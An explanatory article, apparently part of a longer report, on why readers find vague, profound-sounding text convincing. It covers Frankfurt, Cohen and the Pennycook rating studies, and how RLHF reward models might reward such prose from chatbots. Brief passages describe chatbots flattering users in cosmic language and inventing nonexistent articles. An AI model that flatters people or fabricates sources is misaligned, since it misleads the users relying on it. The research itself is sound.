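# Why users find vague, profound-sounding AI output convincing, and how to measure it

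## What makes a text vague yet profound-sounding

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluently in almost any style, including styles people associate with wisdom or expertise. Some of that prose sounds profound but has very little meaning. Philosophers began studying this kind of writing in the 1980s, and psychologists began measuring readers' reactions to it in 2015, well before chatbots were widely used.

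Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Why do I keep putting off work that I care about?" Here are three invented answers:

- A specific one: "You probably put off tasks when the first step is unclear. Tonight, write down what the first ten minutes of work would be, and do those ten minutes tomorrow before you open your email."
- A mystical one: "Delay is the soul's way of listening for what has not yet arrived. When you cease to resist the stillness, the work will begin to move through you."
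- A jargon-laden one: "Procrastination emerges when your motivational architecture falls out of alignment with your executive bandwidth, which recursively destabilises the affective loop of engagement."

The specific answer may well be wrong. For example, the asker may know exactly what the first step is and dread it. But she can check the answer against her own week, and she can try the advice tomorrow. The mystical answer gives her nothing to check. The jargon-laden answer sounds technical rather than mystical, but it leaves her just as stuck, because she can't find out whether her "motivational architecture" is out of alignment or what it would be like if it were.

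Psychologists call sentences of this kind pseudo-profound statements. They are grammatical and suggest deep meaning, but have no meaning that a reader can state clearly. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) used computer-generated examples such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The grammar matters because a well-formed sentence implies that someone had something to communicate, which the same words in random order would not.

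### Where the fault lies

Most of this literature uses the word "bullshit", and the best-known analysis of it is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On bullshit* (1988). Frankfurt says the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are". A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is and hides this indifference. Bullshit therefore need not be false. In Frankfurt's example, Wittgenstein visited a friend who had had her tonsils out. She said she felt like a run-over dog, and he objected in disgust that she didn't know how a run-over dog feels. Her sentence is clear, but as Frankfurt reads the story, Wittgenstein minds that she takes no interest in whether it is accurate.

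*Deeper into Bullshit*, by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, instead examines a kind of academic prose whose writers may be sincere. Cohen's model example is a sentence by the French philosopher Etienne Balibar about dialectic and class struggle, which sounds good when read quickly but stops making sense when read slowly. Cohen knows Balibar to be an honest thinker, so he looks for the fault in the text. He calls a text bullshit when it is unclarifiable, meaning that it is obscure and any apparent clarification is no longer recognisable as a version of the original. The mystical answer above fits this definition. "You need rest" and "You haven't decided what you want" would both be clear replacements, but neither has the better claim to be what the answer meant.

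Cohen also counts less obvious kinds of unclarity. A sentence can be clear in itself but have no point that anyone can grasp in context, or a statement can be offered as support for another when nobody can see how it supports the other. A long answer can have either fault even if each of its sentences is clear.

He also offers a test, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown, in which a reader adds a "not" to the text or removes one. If the result is just as plausible as the original, the text is unclear, because a reader who would react the same way to both has not grasped what either one asserts. For example, "Delay is not the soul's way of listening" sounds about as wise as "Delay is the soul's way of listening." But adding a "not" to "You put off tasks when the first step is unclear" produces a different claim, and the asker would have an opinion about it.

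Cohen presents the test only as a sufficient condition for unclarity, so a text that passes may still be unclear. A clear sentence can also fail the test. "The number of people now in Paris is even" is clear, but it is exactly as plausible as its denial because the reader has no evidence either way. Equal plausibility should therefore count against a text only when the reader also can't say how adding "not" would change its meaning.

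Cohen declines to define "clear", and according to the magazine Prospect, Frankfurt replied that this exposed Cohen to his own criticism. The objection seems fair as philosophy, but it matters less for experiments, where a procedure can partly replace a definition. Researchers can ask several competent readers to restate a text in plain words and check whether their versions mean the same thing.

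Cohen's account suits the study of readers better than Frankfurt's. Wilson (2025) notes in *Rethinking Bullshit Receptivity* that psychologists usually justify their test sentences by citing Frankfurt, since a random generator has no regard for truth. Wilson accepts that the generator is indifferent to truth, but argues that this is irrelevant to why people respond to the sentences as they do, because readers would see the same words if a sincere mystic had written them. A researcher who uses Cohen's notion can ask whether people find unclarifiable statements profound without a theory of what the writer intended.

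Since 2024 philosophers have argued over whether "ChatGPT is bullshit". Those who say it is follow Frankfurt, arguing that a language model's output is bullshit whatever it contains, because the model has no concern for truth. Wyatt, in *Output first*, sets out the objection that this view counts too much as bullshit. In one of his examples, a chatbot supplies a list of five articles, none of which exist. In another, a chatbot's report on a draft paper identifies real flaws that the author had missed. The Frankfurt-style view counts both as bullshit, when only the list should count. Researchers can study how a model's prose affects readers without settling whether the model can care about truth.

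Cohen explains why these texts are vague better than why they appeal to readers. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (Cova, 2024) is more useful on their appeal. It defines bullshit as a claim that looks like an interesting contribution to some inquiry but that a minimally competent person would find much less interesting on inspection. This definition is broad enough to include homeopathy and a menu that gives sardines in oil a princely name. It also includes what Daniel Dennett calls deepities, sentences with one reading that is true but trivial and another that is surprising but false. For example, "Love is just a word" is trivially true of the word "love" but false of love itself. A deepity is not strictly unclarifiable, since each reading can be stated clearly, but a reader who never separates the two can find it just as impressive as a text that is. The texts at issue here impress on a quick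 reading but stop impressing when the reader asks what they mean, rather than whether they are true.

### Near neighbours

Vague profundity differs from plain falsehood because it is unclear. "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false, but it is clear enough for someone to correct. A vague text is harder to correct, which is partly why it is hard to spot.

A good hedge adds information, even though honest hedging can look vague. "This drug probably lowers the risk a little, though the trials were small" tells a patient how far to rely on the claim and why. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls dishonest hedges "weasel words", qualifiers that dodge a firm statement, and gives the example "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." A writer who hedges honestly can usually specify which studies and which cases they mean.

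Liang and colleagues also separate "empty rhetoric", flowery language that adds no substance, from sycophancy, by which they mean insincere flattery and agreement. Flattery is usually clear. The meaning of "That's an excellent and insightful point" is plain, but the praise may be undeserved. The two can occur together, as when a chatbot tells a user in cosmic language that he has seen what others cannot. If a study scores such an answer only as a whole, its results won't show whether the user liked the flattery or the empty rhetoric.

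It is harder to tell just by reading whether a technical term has a precise meaning. Psychologists have tests for "executive function", so a psychologist who uses the term can explain what she would measure. "Executive bandwidth", in the invented answer, sounds similar but has no such tests. The number of long words in a text is therefore poor evidence of whether the text is vague.

Poetry is a difficulty for Cohen because a good poem may be unclarifiable. He could excuse it on the ground that its author offers it as poetry, but that would make the author's intentions matter again. Instead, he says that an unclarifiable text can be valuable for its suggestiveness, and that bullshit lacks this quality. But a reader can find almost anything suggestive. Cova reports a similar objection, that the psychologists' random sentences could have given people glimpses of insight and wisdom however they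 were produced. Under Wyatt's own definition, an assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. This helps because it shifts attention from what the writer meant to what the reader was trying to find out. Someone who wants to finish a report by Friday can then object to the listening soul, even though it would be a fair response to a request for a poem about delay.

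### An aphorism and a law of physics

"The last will be first, and the first last", from the Gospel of Matthew, sounds like a riddle out of context, and a machine that shuffled opposites might produce something similar. Yet a Christian reader can restate it (God's kingdom will not follow the world's ranking of people) and would react very differently to "The last will stay last". So the saying is meaningful rather than merely profound-sounding, at least for readers who know the tradition. Other sayings are much harder to paraphrase. Cohen quotes the historian of philosophy Fung Yu-lan, who held that the sayings of the Chinese philosophers make up in suggestiveness for what they lack in articulateness, but Cohen declines to go that far. It seems right to leave some aphorisms undecided. Even a sound aphorism can be pointless in the wrong context, as the line from Matthew would be, though still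 clear, if a chatbot offered it to someone who asked whether to sign a lease.

Expert language raises the opposite worry, that a reader will mistake her own ignorance for a defect in the text. Cova takes two sentences from a psychological questionnaire. One, that the total entropy of interacting thermodynamic systems increases in a natural process, is standard physics. The other, about thermal equilibria, ends "the capacity of that atomic structure disperses throughout the object" and is nonsense. Cova admits being unable to tell them apart. An outsider who tried the negation test would find both sentences unclear. A physicist would recognize that denying the entropy sentence means denying the second law of thermodynamics, and she could illustrate it with hot coffee, which cools to room temperature and never draws the heat back. Cova therefore specifies that whoever applies the test must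 have a basic grasp of the terms.

But the people such text impresses are often outsiders. The anthropologist Dan Sperber observes in *The Guru Effect* that readers all too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". This can happen with real physics as easily as with fake physics, so a reader can't use her awe to tell which one she is reading.

### How a model's training could matter

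People wrote this way long before machines did. But readers' reactions can shape how a language model writes, because developers train it partly on approval.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They run an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The text includes tax guides and horoscopes, and the model picks up both registers. It is not yet a good assistant, so developers then typically train it on examples of good answers, and after that on judgements of its own answers.

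The best-known method for this later stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two answers to one question and pick the better. Since no company could hire enough raters to judge everything a model writes during training, developers use the raters' choices to train another model, the reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and puts out a score, r. In the standard version they fit the scores so that, for answers A and B,

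P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either one, and if A scores one point higher, they would pick A about 73% of the time. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that scored well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

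Truth and clarity appear nowhere in the formula. They enter only so far as raters choose answers that have them. If raters lean towards the answer that sounds wiser, the reward model will pick up the lean and the language model will drift after it; if vague answers annoy them, the same machinery will push vagueness out. Nobody has to want obscurity for the bad outcome to happen. Cohen quotes a remark by the philosopher Michael Otsuka that many academics aim at profundity and end up obscure, because their clear sentences are visibly not profound, even to themselves. (Where a program can check the answer, as in much mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly and a vague answer earns nothing. Most advice has no such check.)

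Developers and researchers also use LLM judges, which are language models that follow written instructions to grade or compare answers in place of a person. Liang and colleagues, for example, gave OpenAI's o3-mini descriptions of empty rhetoric, weasel words and other categories and had it label other models' answers. A judge is cheap and fast, but its own training could have biased it toward grand language.

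Researchers need different evidence to tell whether vague, profound-sounding text impresses people, whether models produce it and whether training rewards it. Rating experiments can help answer the first question, but they don't measure how often a chatbot writes that way. To measure that, researchers need samples of model output from both ordinary prompts and real conversations. They also need to know what the user asked for, since a user who asks a model to sound like an oracle will probably get that style. A mystical answer also doesn't show that training rewarded mysticism, because the model could have learned the style from existing text such as horoscopes.

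Showing that vagueness is rewarded requires either the scores that answers receive or a comparison of the same model before and after training. The cleanest comparison uses two answers to the same question that differ, as nearly as possible, only in how vague they are. Vagueness is rewarded if a rater, a judge or a reward model scores the vaguer answer higher even though it is no more useful. A high rating for profundity isn't enough to show this, because the person who keeps putting off her work might call the answer about the soul deeper and still want the one about the first ten minutes.

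## How people rate meaningless statements

A high rating for profundity shows what impresses a reader, though it may not show what she wants from an answer. Psychologists have collected such ratings since 2015, when Pennycook and colleagues began with four studies of about 800 people in total. They tested whether people would find meaningless sentences profound, and whether some people would do so more than others.

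### The four studies

The researchers took their sentences from two websites. Wisdom of Chopra picks words at random from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a bestselling author on spirituality and alternative medicine, and fits them into grammatical sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The New Age Bullshit Generator does the same with a list of profound-sounding words that its author, Seb Pearce, compiled. Its sentences tend to be longer, and one contains the phrase "a self-aware blossoming of being that will align us with the nexus itself".

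Participants read that the researchers were "interested in how people experience the profound" and that the statements came from "relevant websites". The researchers did not mention that a program had written the statements. The instructions defined profound as "of deep meaning; of great and broadly inclusive significance" and asked participants to "take a moment to think about what it might mean" before rating each statement. Participants could choose 1 ("not at all profound"), 2 ("somewhat"), 3 ("fairly"), 4 ("definitely") or 5 ("very profound").

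In Study 1, 279 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo in Canada rated how profound ten random sentences were. The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and every sentence averaged above 2. Of the students, 27.2% gave the set an average above 3, while 18.3% averaged below 2. Many weren't reading closely, since 35.4% missed an instruction to type a set phrase under a list of hobbies, but the results were similar without them.

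People rarely meet randomly generated sentences, so in Study 2 the researchers added ten of Chopra's own tweets, which they picked for vagueness, to twenty random sentences. The participants were 187 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They rated the tweets (2.77) a little higher than the random sentences (2.46). Each person's average ratings for the two sets were strongly correlated (0.88), so people who rated the random sentences highly usually rated the tweets highly too.

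In Study 3, the researchers checked whether participants would call anything profound by having another 114 Americans rate four kinds of statement in shuffled order. These were random sentences, Chopra's tweets, motivational quotations ("A river cuts through a rock, not because of its power but its persistence") and mundane statements ("Most people enjoy some sort of music"). The mundane statements averaged 1.44, the random sentences and tweets together 2.72, and the quotations 3.05. Participants distinguished between the kinds, but rated the pseudo-profound statements much closer to the quotations than to the mundane ones.

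The gap was wider in Study 4, which used only random sentences (average 2.29) and quotations (3.13). In *Finding meaning in the clouds*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019) later gave the same two lists to 201 Americans and got almost identical averages, 2.31 and 3.13.

The researchers also tested participants' reasoning and asked about their beliefs. The table gives the main correlations with receptivity, a person's average rating of the pseudo-profound statements. A dash means the researchers didn't use the measure in that study.

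| Measure | Study 1 (279 people) | Study 2 (187) | Study 3 (114) | Study 4 (232) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | −0.33 | – | – | – |
| Heuristics and biases test | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| Vocabulary test | −0.37 | −0.30 | – | – |
| Ontological confusion | 0.31 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Religious belief | 0.27 | 0.27 | – | – |
| Paranormal belief | – | 0.35 | – | 0.30 |
| Belief in alternative medicine | – | – | – | 0.24 |
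| Belief in conspiracies | – | – | – | 0.17 |

Both reasoning tests use questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first. "Ontological confusion" means taking a sentence such as "A rock lives for a long time" as literally true.

These correlations are consistent but modest. A correlation of −0.33 means that scores on the reflection test account for about a tenth of the variation in receptivity (0.33² ≈ 0.11), so many good reasoners must have given high ratings. People's descriptions of their own thinking predicted receptivity less well than their test performance did. In Study 2, the correlation between receptivity and "need for cognition", a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking hard, was only −0.13 and not statistically significant.

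### Accepting too much or noticing too little

Pennycook and colleagues proposed two explanations for high ratings. The first draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued, following Spinoza, that people must believe a statement to understand it and need further effort to reject it. A reader who doesn't make that effort gives a random sentence the same benefit of the doubt as any other. This is a response bias, a tendency to give high ratings whatever the content. Pennycook and colleagues compare it to a 1949 classroom demonstration in which the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student the same vague personality sketch, taken mostly from an astrology book. Every student rated the test that had supposedly produced the sketch as good or perfect.

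The second explanation is that some readers don't notice when a sentence needs a closer look. A reader who can't work out what "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" means can blame the sentence or herself. Pennycook and colleagues expected careful reasoners to be more likely to blame the sentence, and more intuitive readers to rely on a first impression, which vagueness makes more favourable. Intuitive readers who do this lack sensitivity, meaning that they don't rate meaningful statements much higher than meaningless ones.

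Study 3 gave some support for a response bias. Participants gave mundane statements the lowest score 80% of the time, but 22 people rated these statements so much higher that they were statistical outliers. The same 22 also rated the pseudo-profound statements higher than other participants did, and scored worse on the reasoning test. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that such people are uncritically open-minded. But some of them may have been clicking without reading, which would produce much the same pattern.

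Receptivity alone can't separate the two explanations. Suppose two invented readers, Ana and Ben, rate the statements from Study 3:

| Reader | Mundane | Pseudo-profound | Motivational | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

Ana and Ben both have a receptivity of 2.6, so a researcher who showed them only the random sentences would think them equally easy to impress. But Ana gives every statement about the same rating, including the remark about music. Ben also overrates the random sentences, but he rates the quotations much higher. A warning to be sceptical might lower all of Ana's ratings without making her better at telling the statements apart.

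Pennycook and colleagues calculated sensitivity as in the table, subtracting each person's average rating of the pseudo-profound statements from their average rating of the quotations. Walker and colleagues subtract the other way round, so a high score in their data means poor sensitivity. In Study 3, better reasoners had higher sensitivity (a correlation of 0.23) and did not rate the quotations significantly lower than other people did. That suggests they were noticing something about the pseudo-profound statements rather than rating everything lower. In Study 4 the correlation was only 0.10, which is not significant, although it was 0.19 among participants who didn't report knowing who Chopra was.

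### What signal detection adds

A difference score also depends on how people use the rating scale. Suppose Ben gives the ten random sentences three 1s, six 3s and a 5, and the ten quotations one 1, four 3s and five 5s. A third reader, Cleo, sorts the statements exactly as he does but dislikes extremes, so she gives a 2 wherever he gives a 1 and a 4 wherever he gives a 5. Her sensitivity is 0.6, half of Ben's.

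Signal detection theory has measures that avoid this problem by using only the order of the ratings. One is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a quotation has a higher rating than a random sentence when one of each is picked at random, with ties counting as half. Someone who can't tell them apart scores 0.5, and someone who rates every quotation above every random sentence scores 1. Ben and Cleo both score 0.73.

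Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled readers rating true and fake news from 1 to 7. They held the readers' ability to tell the two apart constant and changed only how the readers used the scale. The difference score was 0.997 when readers spread their ratings over the whole scale and 2.180 when they gave mostly 1s and 7s, while the area under the curve hardly changed.

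Bainbridge, Quinlan and colleagues (2018), in *Openness/Intellect and Susceptibility to Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, applied signal detection to profundity itself. They asked students whether they agreed that each statement was profound. Agreement about a quotation counted as a hit and agreement about a random sentence as a false alarm. If H and F are the proportions of hits and false alarms, then

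sensitivity (d′) = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = [z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A reader who agrees equally often about both kinds of statement has a d′ of 0. A reader who is generous to both has a positive bias.

In the first study, 140 students in Melbourne agreed that, on average, 10 of 12 quotations and 7.3 of 12 random sentences were profound. Their average d′ was 0.73 and average bias 0.65, so they could tell the two kinds apart to some extent but were generous to both. Across this study and a second one with 157 students in Toronto, the intelligence measures correlated with d′ in three of four cases and never with response bias. This is clearer support than the original difference scores gave for the idea that better reasoners notice a problem with the random sentences.

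### Could the sentences mean something after all?

A rating of 4 for a random sentence is a mistake only if the sentence is meaningless. Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objected that the researchers had assumed the sentences were meaningless because of how a computer made them, and had ignored their effect on readers. Dalton shared "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" with a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than ten years. She found it interesting, and kept thinking about it after learning that it came from a computer. In Dalton's Buddhist interpretation, "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. Dalton thinks a reader may need minutes or even months with such a sentence, as with a Zen koan, but admits to getting nothing from one about "the quantum soup itself".

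Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) reply in *It's still bullshit* that whether a statement is bullshit depends on how someone produced it, so it doesn't matter whether a reader finds meaning in it. That follows Frankfurt, but it doesn't answer Dalton, whose point was about readers. They add that Dalton's argument would affect their results only if random sentences were as likely to be profound as human ones, and that participants rated the quotations higher. But if higher ratings are evidence that the quotations mean more, then the random sentences' rating of 2.6 ought to be some evidence that they mean something.

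Pennycook and colleagues have a better argument against Dalton from the reasoning tests. If the sentences had a depth that takes thought to find, thoughtful people should find it most often, yet better reasoners gave lower ratings. In case only some of the sentences have such depth, Pennycook and colleagues went back to Study 2 and compared the five random sentences with the highest ratings to the five with the lowest. "Perceptual reality transcends subtle truth" was among the highest, at 2.87, and "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity" was the lowest, at 2.16. If Dalton were right, the link between good reasoning and low ratings should have been weaker for the top five, but it was stronger, with a correlation of −0.36 against −0.23 for the bottom five. This counts against Dalton, though it is one comparison made after the fact, with a p-value of 0.038, and people who do well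 on puzzles needn't be the people who get most out of koans.

A useful variant of Cohen's negation test is to swap the sentence's subject and object. The result, "Infinite phenomena quiet wholeness", can just as easily be given a Buddhist interpretation, in which endless passing thoughts drown out the sense that everything is one. A reader who finds both versions equally wise hasn't learned from the sentence which of the two things quiets the other. Dalton's friend may have had a real insight, but she seems to have supplied most of it herself. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that reflective people may also supply a meaning, but then give the sentence a low rating because they realise the meaning came from them.

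### Problems with the scale and the statements

Four of the five options on the original scale describe a statement as at least somewhat profound. Someone who thinks a statement might have some depth has to choose one of those four, and someone who clicks at random will average 3. The average rating of 2.6 in Study 1 is therefore poor evidence that the students were strongly impressed. Comparing ratings of different statements on the same scale is more useful.

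Bainbridge and colleagues point out that the lopsided scale also distorts sensitivity. A reader who rates every random sentence "somewhat profound" and every quotation "very profound" gets a sensitivity of 3, while one who correctly rates the random sentences "not at all profound" but the quotations only "somewhat profound" gets a 1. They therefore used four options, two for disagreeing that a statement was profound and two for agreeing. The random sentences still averaged 2.66 in Melbourne and 2.68 in Toronto, slightly on the agreeing side of the 2.5 midpoint. So the lopsided scale can't fully explain why people rate random sentences as profound, although some of the agreement may have been indecision, since there was no neutral option.

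The instructions are harder to rule out as an explanation. Participants were told that the researchers were interested in the profound and were asked to think about what each statement might mean, which strongly implies that it means something. Pennycook and colleagues accept that participants may assume this about statements in a psychology study. They add that vagueness could even suggest a meaning too important to state plainly. The instructions didn't make everything seem profound, since mundane statements averaged only 1.44. But someone puzzled by a statement has more reason to rely on that implication than someone reading a plain statement about music. Bainbridge and colleagues used almost the same instructions, so their results don't help settle whether the instructions raised the ratings.

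Results from one set of statements may not extend to others. A researcher who averages ratings across ten statements and then tests only for differences between people treats those ten as fixed, so the test supports a conclusion about how other people would rate the same statements, but not about how anyone would rate new ones. Pennycook and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their comparisons with statements instead of people as the unit of analysis, and the quotations were still rated more profound. Bainbridge and colleagues used a model that allows for chance differences among both people and statements. Ratings varied among statements of the same kind, but the quotations were still rated more profound, by 0.61 points in Melbourne and 0.44 in Toronto, where students rated thirty statements of each kind.

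However, the random sentences are full of New Age words while the quotations are in plain language, and no statistical model can fix that. A reader who can't stand the word "quantum" will therefore score as sensitive without considering whether any sentence means anything. Recognising the style may also raise sensitivity scores. In Study 2, participants who knew of Chopra gave the random sentences a lower average rating than other participants did (2.3 against 2.6), though this difference was not significant in the two later studies.

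Not everyone admires the quotations, either. In the comments on Language Log's *New frontiers in bullshitology* (2015), a reader from Vancouver objected to "A wet person does not fear the rain" because cold rain can cause hypothermia, which gives someone already soaked good reason to fear it. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity measure needs meaningful statements that correspond more directly to the meaningless ones.

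### From one sentence to a long answer

If a chatbot user calls one mystical sentence profound, that is only weak evidence that she is easily impressed. The ten ratings in Study 1 together made a fairly reliable score, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how well the items agree) of 0.82. For ten items, that implies an average correlation of only about 0.3 between the ratings of any two sentences.

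Averages over many people and many sentences are better evidence than one person's rating of one sentence. People who try to make sense of a vague sentence, without being warned about it, often find some depth in it. They rated Chopra's tweets at least as profound as randomly generated sentences, so the same could easily happen with a sentence that a chatbot wrote.

A long answer gives the reader more text to judge. She asked a question, so she can check whether the answer addresses it, whereas the participants had no question in mind. She also knows that a program is answering, and may trust it more or less than she would an unnamed website.

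The surrounding text also matters. Another commenter on Language Log quotes the philosopher J. L. Austin: "Sentences are not as such either true or false". On its own this might pass for a generator's output, and the commenter argues that nobody can judge it without reading further. Similarly, the next paragraph of a chatbot's answer might explain an obscure sentence, or might just add another. Most answers will also mix the vague with the sensible. Good advice in the first half could make a reader more charitable towards a grand conclusion or make the conclusion look silly by contrast, and ratings of isolated sentences can't show which. Such ratings also miss the case Cohen describes, where every sentence is clear but nobody can see how one supports the next.

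## Which readers are most receptive

Some people rate random sentences much more highly than others do. Since Pennycook and colleagues first measured this difference, dozens of experiments have examined why. *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems* (Sepúlveda-Páez, Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) combined them in twelve meta-analyses. These cover 46 experiments with more than 13,600 participants, mostly in Canada and the United States, according to *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025).

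Receptive people tended to score lower on tests of cognitive reflection, verbal ability and arithmetic. Of the three, cognitive reflection had the strongest link with receptivity. Receptive people also put more faith in intuition and were more likely to believe in the paranormal, religion and conspiracies.

Receptive people also gave higher ratings to motivational quotations and even to mundane statements, so the scale partly measures a response bias, like that of the invented reader Ana. Data from Walker and colleagues suggest that it measures more than this bias, because better reasoners were mainly less impressed by the nonsense. Across three experiments, reflection scores correlated with ratings of random sentences at −0.37, −0.26 and −0.37, but with ratings of quotations at only about −0.2.

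Careless participants could produce some of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will rate the randomly generated sentences higher than most people do, rate the quotations about the same as most people do, and probably fail the reflection test. But the 2015 results held when the inattentive students were excluded, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### How much a score reveals about one person

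These correlations are easier to judge as the chance of correctly guessing which of two strangers is more receptive. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.37 means that the better reasoner will be the less receptive about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At −0.26 the figure is 58%. Faith in intuition predicts receptivity about as well. *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit* (Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar, 2020) found a correlation of 0.39 among 543 Americans, so the person with more faith in intuition would be the more receptive 63% of the time. The 2015 correlations imply that such guesses would be right 60% to 62% of the time based on vocabulary, about as often based on paranormal belief, and 55% of the time based on belief in conspiracies.

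Such links are real but too weak to identify vulnerable individuals well. Suppose a company gave 1,000 users a reflection test and sent a warning about vague answers to the 200 with the lowest scores. With a correlation of −0.37, about 73 of those 200 would be among the 200 most receptive users, compared with 40 if the company had chosen people at random. The other 127 or so warnings would go to less receptive users, and the same number of the most receptive users would get no warning.

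Adding more questionnaires would have limited benefit because the traits they measure overlap. *Mind over matter?* (Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 300 people and found that those with stronger paranormal beliefs relied more on intuition and less on analysis. A company that already knew how much a user trusted her hunches would therefore learn less by asking about telepathy. The tests are also imperfect. Dolan notes that critics have questioned the reliability of both the receptivity scale and the reflection test, and that the reflection test partly measures skill with numbers.

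### Seeing patterns in noise

Walker and colleagues suspected that receptivity is related to how readily people see patterns. Missing a predator in the grass is far more dangerous than mistaking the wind for one, so evolution could have favoured seeing too many patterns. Someone especially prone to this might also find meaning in a sentence that has none.

They recruited 627 Americans for three experiments. In the first, participants judged whether random coin-flip sequences were random or determined in advance. In the second, some looked for patterns in Jackson Pollock's drip paintings and others in Victor Vasarely's geometric ones. In the third, participants looked at 24 grainy pictures, half of which contained a hidden object, and used data on imaginary patients to judge whether a food additive affected a disease. The table gives the correlations with receptivity.

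| Task | No real pattern | Real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips: judging them determined | 0.35 | – |
| Paintings: seeing a pattern | 0.30 (Pollock) | −0.23 (Vasarely) |
| Grainy pictures: reporting an object | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Additives and disease: size of error | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The grainy-picture result is the most convincing of these. Participants who simply liked saying yes would have reported objects in both kinds of picture, but receptivity was associated only with seeing objects that weren't there. The additive result is harder to interpret because people who misjudged the real links were also more receptive. They may have had trouble reading the tables, or not bothered to read them.

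Adjusting for reflection scores barely weakened the results (the coin-flip correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.30), so seeing false patterns seems partly separate from poor reasoning. Walker and colleagues say their data can't show which causes which, or whether some third trait causes both. They cite earlier experiments in which people who felt a lack of control saw more false patterns, and suggest that restoring a sense of control might make people less receptive.

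### Shuffled physics and business jargon

Most of this research uses New Age language, but a chatbot's empty answer may sound technical instead. Evans and colleagues created scientific-sounding nonsense by replacing the central words in physical laws with random entries from a physics glossary; one resulting sentence mentions "a stiff photon". Across three studies, 1,948 Americans rated how truthful such sentences were from 1 to 5. In the two studies that also included genuine laws, those laws averaged 3.01 and the nonsense versions 2.75, so participants could only just tell them apart.

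Evans and colleagues had expected receptivity to shuffled physics laws to be unrelated to receptivity to mystical nonsense, or even negatively related. Instead, the two correlated at 0.60. Rating habits explain some of this, since people who gave high ratings to shuffled laws also gave high ratings to genuine ones (0.62). But ratings of the genuine laws correlated with ratings of the mystical sentences at only 0.34. If participants had differed only in how generously they rated, that correlation should have been higher, so people who are receptive to one kind of nonsense do seem to be more receptive to the other.

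Respect for science was no protection. People who believed more strongly in science rated the shuffled laws very slightly higher (0.12). Scientific literacy did little either. In the third study, participants answered seven true-or-false questions, such as whether the centre of the Earth is very hot, and their scores had no significant relation to how true they found the shuffled laws once Evans and colleagues had accounted for receptivity to mystical sentences. More literate participants did show a weaker link between the two kinds of receptivity, but the difference was small. The slope was about 0.54 for people one standard deviation above average in literacy and 0.66 for people one below. (Seven questions at this level can't say much about how a physicist would have done.)

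Shane Littrell, a psychologist at Cornell University, built a similar scale for office language. *New study finds link between receptivity to "corporate bullshit" and weaker leadership* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes four studies in which 1,018 working adults in the United States and Canada rated the "business savvy" of statements, some quoted from business leaders and others assembled from buzzwords by an algorithm. People more impressed by the buzzword statements did worse on tests of analytic thinking and chose worse responses to workplace scenarios. They were also more likely to find mission statements inspiring and their supervisors charismatic.

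Worse decisions were linked to being impressed by empty business language, not to liking business language in general. Insurance Business' *‘Corporate Bull----’* quotes Littrell's results from a more highly educated corporate sample, in which people impressed by empty statements again made worse decisions, while those impressed by real ones made better decisions. The abstract, reproduced in Stewart-Williams' *People Prone to Corporate Bullshit Tend to Make Worse Leaders*, also distinguishes receptivity to corporate bullshit from a general affinity for corporate speech.

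Littrell argues that receptivity depends heavily on context. His example is a business professional who thinks talk of "vibrational energies" is stupid, then goes to work and falls for a "customer differentiated value proposition". Evans and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between being impressed by mysticism and being impressed by shuffled physics, but that still allows for many people like this. If two people were picked at random, the one more impressed by mysticism would be less impressed by shuffled physics than the other about 30% of the time.

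There is also reason to expect expertise to help readers detect nonsense only in their own field. A reader has to know what a transverse wave is to see that a sentence about one is nonsense, and that knowledge doesn't help her judge a sentence about value propositions. An expert may be too patient outside her own field, because she is used to difficult sentences that turn out to mean something. This is an argument rather than a finding, and testing it would require giving physicists and managers nonsense from each other's fields. Samples of the general public or of office workers can't replace that comparison.

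### Politics

Evans and colleagues found that socially conservative Americans were somewhat more receptive to mystical sentences (a correlation of 0.29). The correlation with economic conservatism was about half as large (0.14). Both correlations were weaker for shuffled physics. Support for free markets correlated with receptivity to mystical sentences (0.20) but had no significant relation to receptivity to shuffled physics. It is odd that social conservatives rated the shuffled physics higher, since they believed in science a good deal less than other participants (−0.44).

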